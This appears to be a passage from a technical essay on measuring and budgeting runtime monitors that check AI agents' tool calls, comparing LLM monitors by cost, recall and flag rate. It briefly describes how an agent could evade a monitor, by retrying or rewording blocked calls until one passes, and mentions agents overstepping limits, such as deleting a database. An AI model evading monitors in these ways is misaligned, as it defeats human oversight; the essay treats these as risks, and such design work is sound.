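A chart of cost and recall can't show this difference. It would even favour a line of code that flags every call, since that has perfect recall, costs nothing and so dominates all 40 configurations. F1 does penalise false alarms, but it hides the choice between catching more and flagging less. A comparison therefore needs cost, recall and flag rate. (The false-positive rate is slightly fairer than the flag rate, which also goes up when a monitor catches more violations. When harm is rare, the two are almost the same.)

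On these three measures together, ten of the eleven rows are on the frontier. The exception is Opus with the whole record, because GLM with the earlier calls is cheaper, catches more and flags less. A frontier tends to grow as measures are added, until it rules out very little. An operator can narrow it by setting a limit on the flag rate. If reviewers can handle flags on 15% of calls, the best recall in the table is GLM's 87.2%, and if they can handle 20%, it is Opus's 94.2%. To compare the monitors on one chart, an operator can plot cost against recall and either leave out every monitor above the limit or label each point with its flag rate.

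Caldwell and colleagues similarly recommend GLM with the earlier calls for a limited budget, and Opus with the request where a single violation would be unacceptable. They also suggest GLM with the whole record to operators who want high recall from a model with downloadable weights. Their results don't support that suggestion, because GLM with the earlier calls has slightly higher recall at about half the cost.

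### Why Opus cost more with less to read

With the policy alone, Opus cost $6.79 per 1,000 calls. Adding the user's request lowered the cost to $4.20, even though it made the prompt longer. Caldwell and colleagues counted input and output tokens at fixed prices, so Opus probably wrote more with the shorter prompt. At an output price of $25 per million tokens, about 100 extra tokens per call would account for the gap. Output length could vary because they set no limit on it and left reasoning on, but they didn't publish output lengths, so this is only an inference. Sonnet 4.6's cost also fell when the request was added, from $3.01 to $2.03, while the other six models cost less with the shorter prompt.

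The wording of the policy may be the cause. Under the policy, the monitor should allow a call only if it stays within what the user's instruction authorises, but in the policy-only condition the monitor isn't given that instruction. The two Claude models may have used tokens reasoning about what was missing.

This also affects one of the main findings, that a fixed policy is not enough. Median recall with the policy alone was 0.5%, but this policy leaves the rules to a document the monitor couldn't read. A policy listing the permitted machines might do much better, although Caldwell and colleagues argue that nobody can write such a list in advance for every job.

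### Mixing two monitors

An operator can also split the traffic between two monitors. If each item goes to monitor B with probability q and to monitor A otherwise, the expected recall is

R = (1 − q)·R_A + q·R_B

The same formula gives the false-positive rate, the flag rate and the mean cost. As q rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line from A to B. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett used this weighted coin toss to show that an operator can reach any point on the outer boundary of a set of classifiers, including points between classifiers. They plotted recall against the false-positive rate and called the boundary the ROC convex hull. They also proved that if reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, some point on this boundary has recall at least as high as that of any single classifier in the set.

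Mixing can rule out monitors that survive a comparison one by one. Sonnet 4.6 is on the three-measure frontier in the ScopeJudge table, but a coin toss between Qwen3.6 and GLM dominates it:

| | Cost per 1,000 calls | Recall | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, plus request | $0.77 | 80.1% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.2, plus earlier calls | $3.22 | 87.2% | 13.3% |
| Half of the calls to each | $2.00 | 83.7% | 14.6% |
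| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plus request | $2.03 | 80.8% | 14.7% |

Cost and flag rate are almost equal, so the advantage is three points of recall, or about 11 violations in the whole test. Kapoor and colleagues left plain GPT-4 off their 2024 frontier for the same reason, since a mixture of two other agents would have done better.

F1 doesn't mix this way. If π is the base rate and φ the flag rate, then

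F1 = 2πR / (φ + π)

Mixing changes both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so the mixture's F1 is a weighted average of the two F1 scores in which the monitor that flags more counts for more than its share of the traffic. If GLM, with an F1 of 0.637, checks half of the calls and nothing checks the rest, the mixture's F1 is 0.47, while the midpoint between 0.637 and zero is 0.32. A straight line between two points on a chart of F1 against cost therefore doesn't give the mixture's score, and the same is true for precision.

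With agents, it is safer to choose the monitor at random once per task than once per call. If each call got a new random choice, an agent could retry a blocked call until it reached the more lenient monitor.

### How a frontier can mislead

The cheapest monitor in a comparison is always on the frontier, however bad it is. Qwen3.6 with the policy alone caught about one violation in 380 and is still on both frontiers in the table. Adding free baselines to the chart helps expose such cases. Flagging every call, for example, has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the violation rate. That is 0.143 here, so this baseline dominates Qwen3.6, whose F1 is 0.005. Trinity-Large with the policy alone is on the F1 frontier of all 40 configurations, but it flagged 0.7% of calls and caught 0.5% of violations, which is slightly worse than flagging calls at random.

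Trinity-Large and Qwen3.6 with the request both cost less than $1 per 1,000 calls, and they flag 24% and 16% of calls, respectively. Caldwell and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they warn that configurations under $1 are on the frontier only because they flag almost nothing.

A frontier also depends on which configurations the researchers tried and which they plotted. The main ScopeJudge chart shows only each model's best-F1 configuration, and GPT-5.4-mini is on that frontier with an F1 of 0.498 at $1.15. It would not be on the frontier if the chart showed all 40 configurations, because Qwen3.6 with the request scores 0.524 at $0.77. The chart omits that configuration because Qwen3.6 scores higher in a more expensive one. Apollo Research ran its main comparison with every model's reasoning set to high, which added $0.10 per session for GPT-5.5 and did little to improve the quality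 of the largest models. A chart of only those runs makes the largest models look more expensive than they need to be.

Changing the test set can also change the frontier. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two kinds of violation by agents. On a curated set, it caught 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of legitimate actions, which was competitive with the other monitors. On AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, it caught only 54% at a false-positive rate of 10%, and other monitors dominated it. Llama Guard was built to recognise harmful content, and that ability only partly carried over to detecting violations by agents.

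A frontier based on F1 also changes with the base rate, because F1 does. If 0.1% of calls were violations instead of 7.7%, and each monitor kept its recall and false-positive rate, GLM with the whole record would have an F1 of 0.026 and GPT-5.4-mini with the policy alone would have 0.032. GPT-5.4-mini would then dominate GLM on F1 and cost while missing three-quarters of violations. A frontier based on recall and false-positive rate avoids this problem.

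A price change can alter which monitors are on the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2025 that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. If the price of Opus 4.8 fell by the same percentage, Opus with the earlier calls would cost $1.95 per 1,000 calls and join the F1 frontier with a score of 0.587. Opus with the request would also join, at $0.84. A frontier based on token counts doesn't change with prices, but it can differ considerably from one based on dollars. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks and on the dollar frontier in one.

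### How sure is it that one monitor dominates another?

Caldwell and colleagues ran each configuration once and published no uncertainty intervals, so some of the differences between neighbouring points on the chart may be due to chance. For example, GLM's recall was one percentage point higher with the earlier calls than with the whole record, a difference of about four of the 380 violations.

The gap between Opus with the request and GLM with the earlier calls is larger, at about 27 violations. Opus missed about 22 and GLM about 49, so they disagreed on between 27 and 71. If the violations were independent, the gap would be three to five standard errors, too large to be due to chance. But the violations come from only 100 runs, and an agent that crosses a boundary once may do so many times in the same run. If the 380 violations carry only as much information as 95 independent ones, the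 gap is 1.6 to 2.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

The bootstrap, which Moon used to put intervals on costs, can also estimate how reliable a claim of dominance is. For ScopeJudge it would go as follows:

1. Draw 100 runs at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, and keep all the calls in each run.
2. Recalculate the cost, recall and false-positive rate of both monitors on this same draw.
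3. Record whether A dominates B.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The share of draws in which A dominates B is the estimate.

Each draw keeps the calls in a run together, for the same reason that Moon kept repeated calls on one problem together. Both monitors use the same draws so that the comparison is paired. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) likewise kept all 27 language versions of each test item together.

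If a study runs each monitor several times, a second stage of the bootstrap can resample those runs. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) first draws questions, then 16 of each model's recorded attempts at each question, and recomputes the frontier each time. ScopeJudge has only one verdict per call from each configuration, so a bootstrap on its data would miss any variation between repeated verdicts.

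Bootstrapping also shows how stable a whole frontier is. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) compared ways of shortening a model's reasoning and plotted its length against four measures of trustworthiness. For each measure, it drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and counted how often the frontier contained exactly the same methods.

| Test | Same frontier recovered |
|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 30.8% |
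| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 67.8% |
| MMLU-ProX (questions in many languages) | 76.6% |
| FaithEval (faithfulness to a given text) | 95.3% |

On HarmBench, the exact same frontier reappeared in fewer than a third of the samples, but its two original members were on the frontier in 91.2% and 99.8% of them. Most of the changes came from other methods near the frontier that sometimes joined it. Reporting how often each monitor is on the frontier is therefore more informative than publishing one frontier as final. *ROM* (2026) reports this frequency for its own method of cutting reasoning short.

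Health economists have long used this kind of analysis to compare treatments. They plot each bootstrap sample by its differences in cost and health, then count how many samples fall in each quarter of the chart. In *Cost-effectiveness of a structured medication review approach for multimorbid older adults*, the new approach was cheaper and better in 92.4% of samples, which is good evidence of dominance. *Cost-effectiveness of habit-based advice for weight control versus usual care* had a much less certain result. The advice was cheaper and better in 31% of samples, more expensive and worse in 25%, cheaper and worse in 24%, and more expensive and better in 20%.

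A may dominate B in a low share of samples even when A is clearly the better choice. If the two monitors are equally accurate and A is clearly cheaper, A is the better choice, but it will have the higher recall in only about half of the samples, so it will dominate B in at most about half. The operator can instead count the samples in which A is cheaper and its recall and false-positive rate are each no more than, say, one percentage point worse than B's. With enough test data, that share will be close to 100% for two equally accurate monitors.

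## Can computing cost and the cost of errors be added into one figure?

When neither of two monitors dominates the other, the operator has to decide how much extra computing and reviewing another catch is worth. One way is to put a price on computing, reviewing and misses, then add up the total for each monitor.

Suppose that a person reviews every flagged item and always judges it correctly. The expected total cost per decision is then

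total cost = c + φ·h + π·(1 − R)·M

where c is the computing cost per decision, φ the flag rate, h the cost of one review, π the base rate, R the recall and M the average cost of a missed unsafe item. Take the earlier monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which flags 10,790 of a million conversations and misses 200 harmful ones. If computing costs a hundredth of a cent per decision, a review $1 and a miss $100, the operator spends $100 on computing and $10,790 on reviews, and the misses do $20,000 of damage.

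*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) proposes a similar sum for language models in general. It adds a price for each error, each second of delay and each question the model declines to answer. On difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models had a lower total than non-reasoning models once an error cost more than one cent, if delay was free. When delay was priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. A monitor's total should also include delay if a user has to wait for the verdict. At $1 a minute, GuardReasoner's delay of 792 milliseconds costs 1.3 cents, about 90 times what its 285 output tokens would cost at Haiku 5.5's price.

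The same arithmetic can compare a monitor with people doing the whole job. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models at checking 1,500 short videos for content that advertisers avoid. The reviewers cost $974, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the two most accurate models, cost $28. The published precision and recall imply roughly 156 errors by the model and 38 by the reviewers, so using the reviewers cost about $8 more for each error avoided. This estimate is probably too low, because the reviewers also supplied the correct answers, and a senior colleague checked only a sample.

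### When a flag blocks the item

Some operators let software block a flagged item without asking anyone. A correct flag then costs nothing, and a false alarm costs whatever harm comes from blocking a safe item, b:

total cost = c + (1 − π)·F·b + π·(1 − R)·M

where F is the false-positive rate. The size of b depends on the product. A customer may leave after a needless refusal, whereas a coding agent may simply find another way to do the job for a fraction of a cent. If users can appeal, the operator also pays for a review of each appeal.

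Agents can also exploit automatic blocking. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a monitor shown only the user's request and the current call has no record of earlier attempts, so an agent can keep changing a rejected call until one version gets through. In that case, recall measured on single calls overstates the protection the monitor provides.

### Where to set the threshold

The ROC curve plots a monitor's recall against its false-positive rate as the threshold falls. To find the best point on it, write the flag rate as πR + (1 − π)F and put that into the formula for reviewed flags:

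total cost = c + πM + (1 − π)·F·h − π·R·(M − h)

A small step along the curve raises F by dF and R by dR. It adds (1 − π)·h·dF in false alarms and saves π·(M − h)·dR in missed harm. The operator should keep lowering the threshold until the two are equal, which happens where

dR/dF = (1 − π)·h / (π·(M − h))

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, and the right side is the ratio of the two expected error costs. A catch saves M − h because someone still has to review it. If flags trigger automatic blocking, the ratio is (1 − π)·b / (π·M), which is the form Drummond and Holte (2005) give in *Cost Curves*. Computing cost does not affect the equation as long as the monitor runs the same computation at every threshold.

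With a base rate of 0.1% and reviews that cost $1 each, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of about 20 if a miss costs $50, 1 if it costs $1,000, and 0.1 if it costs $10,000. Most ROC curves are steep at the left and flatten towards the right, so the best threshold produces more flags when a miss costs more.

The monitor in the example can also run at a higher threshold, with 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The line between its two operating points has a slope of 0.2/0.009, or about 22. The ratio equals that slope when a miss costs $46, as much as 46 reviews. The lower threshold is therefore better if a miss costs more than $46, and the higher one is better if it costs less.

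### What an extra catch costs in ScopeJudge

In ScopeJudge, the choice between Claude Opus 4.8 with the user's request and GLM-5.2 with the agent's earlier calls as well depends on these prices. Per 1,000 calls, 77 of them violations, the figures are:

| | Tokens | Flags | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $4.20 | 188 | 72.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | $3.22 | 133 | 67.1 |
| Difference | $0.98 | 55 | 5.4 |

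If each review costs $1, Opus costs $55.98 more and catches 5.4 more violations, so each extra catch costs about $10. Tokens account for less than 2% of that cost.

A review can cost much more or less than $1. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) assumed a moderator's wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power. Someone who reads 200 tweets an hour at that wage costs 10 cents a review. The videos in the study by Levi and colleagues cost 65 cents each to review, and an expert who needs five minutes at $60 an hour costs $5 a review.

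| Price of a review | Cost of each extra catch | Tokens' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 cents | $0.37 | 50% |
| 10 cents | $1.20 | 15% |
| 65 cents | $6.81 | 3% |
| $1 | $10.39 | 2% |
| $5 | $51.20 | 0.4% |

Tokens make up most of the cost difference between Opus and GLM only if a review costs less than 1.8 cents. That buys about three seconds of a person's time at $20 an hour, so the reviewer would have to be automated. Token costs can also matter if flags block calls automatically and a false alarm does little harm. Opus raises about 50 more false alarms than GLM per 1,000 calls. If each one only makes the agent spend another cent, an extra catch costs 27 cents, and two-thirds of that is for tokens.

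The base rate matters more than any of these prices. If 0.1% of calls were violations instead of 7.7%, and both monitors kept their recall and false-positive rates, Opus would still raise about 54 more flags per 1,000 calls but catch only 0.07 more violations. At $1 a review, each extra catch would cost about $780.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are as careful with 188 flags as with 133. Caldwell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to accept them without understanding them. If reviewers recognise only a share r of the violations they see, the miss term becomes π·(1 − r·R)·M. Suppose they recognise 97% of the violations that GLM flags but only 90% of the violations that Opus flags, because Opus gives them more to read. They would then catch 65 violations with either monitor, and the operator would pay Opus's higher bill without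 catching any more.

### Cost curves

An operator often doesn't know the base rate or the cost of an error in advance. Drummond and Holte devised cost curves to compare classifiers over all possible values at once. If a is the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss, the horizontal axis combines them with the base rate:

x = π·m / (π·m + (1 − π)·a)

At x = 0 only false alarms matter, and at x = 1 only misses do. The vertical axis gives the expected cost as a fraction of the worst possible cost, that of a classifier that gets every item wrong:

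y = (1 − R)·x + F·(1 − x)

Each operating point is thus a straight line from F on the left to the miss rate on the right. At any x, the operating point with the lowest line is the best choice. Flagging nothing gives the line y = x, and flagging everything gives y = 1 − x. A monitor is worth using only where its line lies below both.

For reviewed flags, a = h and m = M − h. In ScopeJudge, the lines for GLM and Opus cross at x = 0.43. GLM is better than flagging nothing when x is above 0.08, and Opus is better than flagging everything when x is below 0.94. These crossings don't depend on prices or the base rate, so an operator needs only a rough estimate of x to choose.

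The method assumes that both costs are finite and that recall and false-positive rate don't change with the base rate. It also leaves out computing cost, which would add c / (π·m + (1 − π)·a) to y on this scale. That term depends on the size of the costs as well as their ratio, so comparing two monitors whose computing costs differ widely requires actual prices.

### Decision curves

Doctors face a similar choice when a test might lead to an unpleasant procedure. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method based on how likely a disease must be before the procedure is worthwhile. This threshold probability, p, also determines how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous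 prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so missing a cancer counts as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

The net benefit of a test is

net benefit = π·R − (1 − π)·F·p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is measured in true positives. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven cases in every 100 people with no false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability p for each test, for treating everyone and for treating no one.

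For monitors, the probability above which an item is worth reviewing depends on the cost of a review, h, and the cost of a miss, M. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold as L/(L + P), where L is the loss from acting needlessly and P is the profit from acting rightly. Here L = h and P = M − h, so the threshold is h/M. If a review costs $1 and a miss costs $100, review is worthwhile for any item with more than a 1% chance of being a miss.

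The method can also include the burden of the test itself. The analyst estimates how many people would be worth testing with a perfect test to find one case, then subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. For a monitor, the amount to subtract is c/(M − h). Net benefit then equals the money the monitor saves compared with having none, divided by M − h, so it ranks monitors in the same order as the total-cost formula.

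This table gives the net benefit per 1,000 ScopeJudge calls, with computing included and reviews at $1. Having no monitor scores zero.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Review every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20% | 49.9 | 42.6 | −153.8 |
| $20 | 5% | 63.5 | 66.2 | 28.4 |
| $100 | 1% | 66.4 | 71.3 | 67.7 |
| $200 | 0.5% | 66.8 | 71.9 | 72.4 |

A decision curve assumes that every miss is equally bad. If the operator uses p as the cut-off for a monitor's scores, the scores must also be true probabilities. Dividing every score by ten would leave the ranking of items unchanged, but an item with a 40% risk would score 4% and might not be reviewed. Reasoning monitors tend to give extreme scores, which need recalibrating before p is used as the cut-off.

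ScopeJudge's recall figures are uncertain. In a 2023 paper on confidence intervals, also called *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. In their example, a useful cancer model was tested on 600 patients, but it would have taken about 20,000 for the confidence intervals to exclude harm. They treat uncertainty as a reason for further research, and describe how analysts look for the point at which the best choice would change.

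If a miss costs $100, Opus's recall advantage of 7 percentage points would have to shrink to 0.7 points before GLM became cheaper. If a miss costs $12, a drop of one point in that advantage would be enough to make GLM cheaper, and one point is only about four of the 380 violations in the test. An operator whose misses cost about $12 therefore has good reason to pay for more labelled data.

### Cost-of-pass

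Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined cost and accuracy for language models that solve problems. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability A, a user who keeps trying needs 1/A attempts on average, so a correct answer costs

v = C / A

This assumes that attempts are independent, that the user can recognise a correct answer, and that a wrong answer does no harm beyond the price of the attempt. Monitors fit these assumptions poorly because they tend to repeat their mistakes, nobody knows which of their verdicts were wrong, and a miss does damage.

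Ranking monitors by computing cost per catch would favour the wrong ones. In ScopeJudge, a catch costs 1.2 cents in tokens with Qwen3.6 when it is given the user's request, 4.8 cents with GLM and 5.8 cents with Opus. Code that flags every call would rank best, because it would catch every violation without using any tokens, even though it would also flag every harmless call.

Erol and colleagues show a similar weakness by having a small model guess at random on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best model that wasn't guessing. These figures use the price of a human expert wherever that is lower, which raises the average for a model that never solves some questions. Erol and colleagues suggest adding penalties for failure, or defining a pass as reaching a minimum recall at an acceptable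 false-positive rate. Under the second definition, a monitor either passes or fails, so the operator buys the cheapest one that passes.

### When a miss could be a catastrophe

Every total above depends on M, and nobody knows M for the worst harms. An agent might overstep a thousand times without consequence and then delete a company's database. The average cost of a miss depends almost entirely on how often such disasters happen and how bad they are, and there may be no past cases to estimate either from. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that even in medicine it is usually impossible to measure the profit from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one.

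Treating M as a range of possible values, as Zellinger and Thomson suggest for uncertain prices, only partly helps. The total rises linearly with M, so the choice depends on the mean of the range, and a few extreme values can largely determine that mean. If M were infinite, the formula would give every monitor that misses anything an infinite cost and could not rank them. An average also treats one loss of $1 billion the same as a million losses of $1,000, although a company might survive only the small ones.

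Lawsuits and fines provide prices, but not necessarily the right ones. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a medical misdiagnosis from malpractice claims, at $500,000 per claim, and multiply by the chance that an error leads to one:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = $333

Here 2/3 is the share of claims that involve a real error, 1/100,000 is the chance of a claim per diagnosis, and 1/100 is the chance of an error. The result is what an error costs the doctor or the insurer, so it excludes harm to patients who never sue.

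Tonneau and colleagues avoid pricing individual misses by comparing the cost of moderation with the largest possible fine. They estimate that preventing 80% of users' exposure to hateful tweets in German would have cost Twitter about $21 million a year, less than half of the €50 million maximum fine under German law at the time. But a company weighs the fine it expects to pay, which is much lower if regulators rarely impose the maximum. The researchers acknowledge that enforcement has lagged.

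An operator can often choose without knowing M precisely, by working out the range of miss costs over which each option is cheapest. For the two ScopeJudge monitors, with $1 reviews and reviewers who make no mistakes, the ranges are:

| Cheapest option | Cost of a miss if 7.7% of calls are violations | Cost of a miss if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | under $2 | under $86 |
| GLM-5.2 | $2 to $10 | $86 to $780 |
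| Opus 4.8 | $10 to $181 | $780 to $15,000 |
| Review every call | over $181 | over $15,000 |

The ranges also make it easier to discuss catastrophes. At the lower base rate, the risk of a $1 billion disaster is enough to justify Opus over GLM if at least one miss in about 1.3 million leads to such a disaster. People may still disagree about whether the risk is that high, but they don't need an exact figure. This works well when all plausible estimates of the cost of a miss fall within one range. If they run from $100 to $1 million, the table doesn't settle the choice.

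The other option is for the operator to set a limit they do know, such as the largest tolerable false-positive rate or the money available, and choose the monitor with the highest recall within that limit. The operator doesn't have to state a price for a catastrophe, though the choice still implies one. Zellinger and Thomson explain that, under suitable mathematical conditions, a limit on errors is equivalent to some price per error.

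If an operator limits flags to 15% of calls and therefore picks GLM over Opus, then per 1,000 calls it saves about $56, at $1 a review, and misses 5.4 more violations. An operator that thinks a missed violation costs more than $10 would do better to raise the limit and hire more reviewers. If qualified reviewers are too scarce to hire, the calculation should price their time above their wage.

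## How should a fixed monitoring budget be spent?

An operator that can't put a price on a miss can set two limits instead: how much to spend, and how many flags its reviewers can read. The task is then to catch as many unsafe items as possible within both limits:

maximise recall, subject to

average spending per item ≤ B

flag rate ≤ K

The operator decides which monitors to run on each item, then which items to flag. With AI agents, spending is often the tighter constraint. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a trade-off between coverage and cost, because a language model can judge an action in the context of all the agent's earlier actions, but auditing every action that way is expensive. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* reports that combining monitors under a budget more than doubled recall compared with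 a naive baseline.

### Which items to flag

Suppose the monitors have already run and only the review limit matters. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933. Their lemma uses the same likelihood ratio as Wald's test, which here is P(score | unsafe) / P(score | safe).

For a given false-positive rate, the rule with the highest recall flags every item whose ratio is above some cut-off. If many items tie at the cut-off, it flags a random share of them. Ranking items by the ratio is also best under a limit on the flag rate, because the probability that an item is unsafe rises with the ratio.

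A monitor's raw score may rank items differently. Some detectors react to the language of jailbreaks even when the request is harmless, so their highest scores can contain many false alarms. In this invented example, a monitor has scored a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful:

| Score | Harmful | Safe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 150 | 5,000 | 30 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 400 | 4,000 | 100 |
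| 0.50 to 0.80 | 200 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Below 0.50 | 250 | 970,000 | 0.26 |

If reviewers can read 5,000 conversations a day and choose those with the highest scores, they read only from the top band and catch about 146 harmful ones. If they rank conversations by likelihood ratio instead, they read the 4,400 in the second band first, then 600 from the top band, and catch about 417. The operator needs labelled examples to estimate the ratios, but doesn't need a new monitor.

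### The price of budget

The cut-off also shows how many more harmful conversations a bigger budget would catch. In the example, the next review would go to a conversation in the top band, which has a 150 in 5,150 chance of being harmful. One more review would therefore add 0.029 catches on average, so one more catch takes about 34 reviews. Mathematicians call the number of catches added per extra review a Lagrange multiplier.

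With two limits there are two multipliers. If λ is the number of catches that one more dollar would buy, and μ the number that one more review would buy, the operator should run a further monitor on an item when

expected catches gained > λ × cost + μ × expected extra flags

The operator doesn't need to know λ or μ in advance. They can try a pair of values on a sample of traffic, add up the spending and the flags, and lower λ if there is money to spare or μ if there is reviewing time to spare. If reviewers still have free time when μ reaches zero, money is the only limit.

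The multipliers can also show that a budget is badly divided. If the last dollar buys 0.5 catches in one product and 0.05 in another, moving a dollar from the second product to the first gains 0.45 catches. The best division has the same λ for every product, unless a miss does more damage in one product than in another.

### Breadth against depth

Suppose an operator has $1,000 to check 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. One monitor costs $0.0002 per decision and has 60% recall. Another costs $0.005 per decision and has 90% recall. Both have a 1% false-positive rate.

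The cheap monitor can check every item for $200 and catches 600 harmful ones. The expensive monitor can check only 200,000 items for the full $1,000. If the operator picks those items at random, about 200 will be harmful, and the monitor will catch 180 of them. That is 18% of all harmful items, and less than a third of what the cheap monitor catches.

Running the cheap monitor on everything leaves $800, enough to run the expensive one on 160,000 items. The obvious choice is the 160,000 the cheap monitor scored highest. These are the 10,590 items it flagged and about 149,000 it scored just below its threshold. The gain depends mostly on how many of the unflagged items are harmful.

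| Harmful items among the 160,000 | Caught if either monitor's flag counts | Caught if only the expensive monitor's flag counts |
|---|---|---|
| 660 | 654 | 594 |
| 800 | 780 | 720 |
| 940 | 906 | 846 |

The first row shows the result if the cheap monitor's scores carry no information below its threshold. The group then contains only a random share of the 400 harmful items the monitor missed, so spending the $800 adds at most 54 catches. The last row shows the result if the scores of harmful and safe items follow two bell curves of equal width. Most of the missed items are then close to the threshold, so the same $800 adds at most 306 catches.

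The operator can find out which row applies by measuring the cheap monitor's recall on labelled examples with the threshold set to flag 16% of traffic. This is a better measure for choosing a cheap monitor for this job than recall at a 1% false-positive rate, because the expensive monitor also checks examples that the cheap one would miss at that stricter threshold.

The table also assumes that the expensive monitor catches 90% of harmful items whether or not the cheap one caught them. The two may well miss some of the same items, but the overlap can't change the totals much here, because the expensive monitor misses only 100 harmful items in a million. If all 100 are among the 400 that the cheap monitor missed, and are spread evenly through them, the total in the middle row is 750 under either rule. That is 30 catches below the higher figure in that row, whereas the quality of the ranking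 makes a difference of about 250. Overlap would matter more if the expensive monitor missed more harmful items.

The choice of rule depends on how many flags reviewers can read. Counting a flag from either monitor produces about 11,500 false alarms, most of them from the cheap monitor. Counting only the expensive monitor's flags produces about 1,600, provided it isn't unusually likely to flag the safe items that the cheap one scored highly. If reviewers can read at most 3,000 flags, the operator would choose the second rule and accept 60 fewer catches.

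If reviewers have time to read all 10,590 items that the cheap monitor has flagged, however, running the expensive monitor on them wastes money, because a second verdict adds no catches. The $53 would be better spent running it on the next 10,590 items in the ranking.

### Ranking items by catches per dollar

So far we have assumed that every verdict from the expensive monitor costs the same, but a long conversation costs more to check than a short one. Choosing what to check then becomes a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to fill a bag of limited capacity with objects of the greatest total value. Here the capacity is the budget, the objects are conversations, each one's weight is the cost of checking it, and its value is the number of catches the check is expected to add.

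Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, showed that the lemma covers this case once cost takes the place of false alarms. He considered an object hidden in one of several boxes. Box k contains it with probability p, each look costs c, and a look overlooks the object with probability α even when it is there. The jth look in that box finds the object with probability

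p × α^(j−1) × (1 − α)

The best plan includes every look for which this probability divided by c is above a single cut-off, and excludes every look for which it is below. The ratio falls with each further look in the same box, so the plan never includes a second look without the first.

For monitors, the ranking is by expected catches gained per dollar. In this example the monitor catches 90% of harmful items, and nothing else has checked them properly yet:

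| Item | Chance of being harmful | Cost of a check | Catches per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 0.5% | $0.002 | 2.25 |
| Average conversation | 1% | $0.005 | 1.80 |
| Long agent run | 5% | $0.083 | 0.54 |

The agent run is ten times as likely to be harmful as the short chat, but it is the first of the three to lose its check if the budget shrinks.

Ranking by value per dollar is optimal if the operator can spend the last few cents on part of a check. Kadane notes that without this option the problem becomes a true knapsack problem, which is much harder to solve exactly. Even then, the ranking loses at most about one check's worth of catches, which is negligible in a budget that covers 160,000 checks.

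The value of a check also depends on what happens after a flag. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority for human review should reflect how likely an output is to be wrong, how much an intervention could change, how serious the consequences are and what the review costs. In its tests on wrong answers from language models, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as this fuller ranking on one measure when reviewers could see 20% of outputs. On a second measure, the fuller ranking did better across a range of budgets and base rates, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

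### When nobody knows the cost in advance

A planner learns the cost of a reasoning monitor's verdict only after the monitor has written it. Deciding how to spend a fixed budget on such verdicts is what operations researchers call a stochastic knapsack problem, in which the planner learns the size of each object only after putting it in the bag.

*Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) examines how much a planner filling a bag gains by reacting to the objects' sizes as they appear. In one example, the bag holds 1 unit and there are three equally valuable objects. The first takes up 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, the second always takes up 0.8, and the third takes up 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The best fixed order packs 1.5 objects on average. A planner who packs the first object, then chooses the second if 0.8 is left or the third if only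 0.4 is left, packs 1.75 on average.

Dean and colleagues proved that a fixed order can always achieve at least a quarter of the value of the best reactive plan. They also cite an older proof that ranking by value divided by expected size is optimal when sizes follow an exponential distribution, where the size so far doesn't help predict how much remains.

A loss as large as a factor of four requires single objects that fill much of the bag. A monitoring budget covers so many verdicts that differences in their cost average out. If the standard deviation of a verdict's cost is twice its mean, the total for 160,000 independent verdicts has a standard deviation of 2/√160,000, or 0.5%, of its mean, which is $4 on a bill of $800. Ranking by expected catches divided by expected cost is therefore good enough if the operator keeps a small reserve. The reserve would need to be much larger if costs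 rose together, for example because a model update made every verdict longer.

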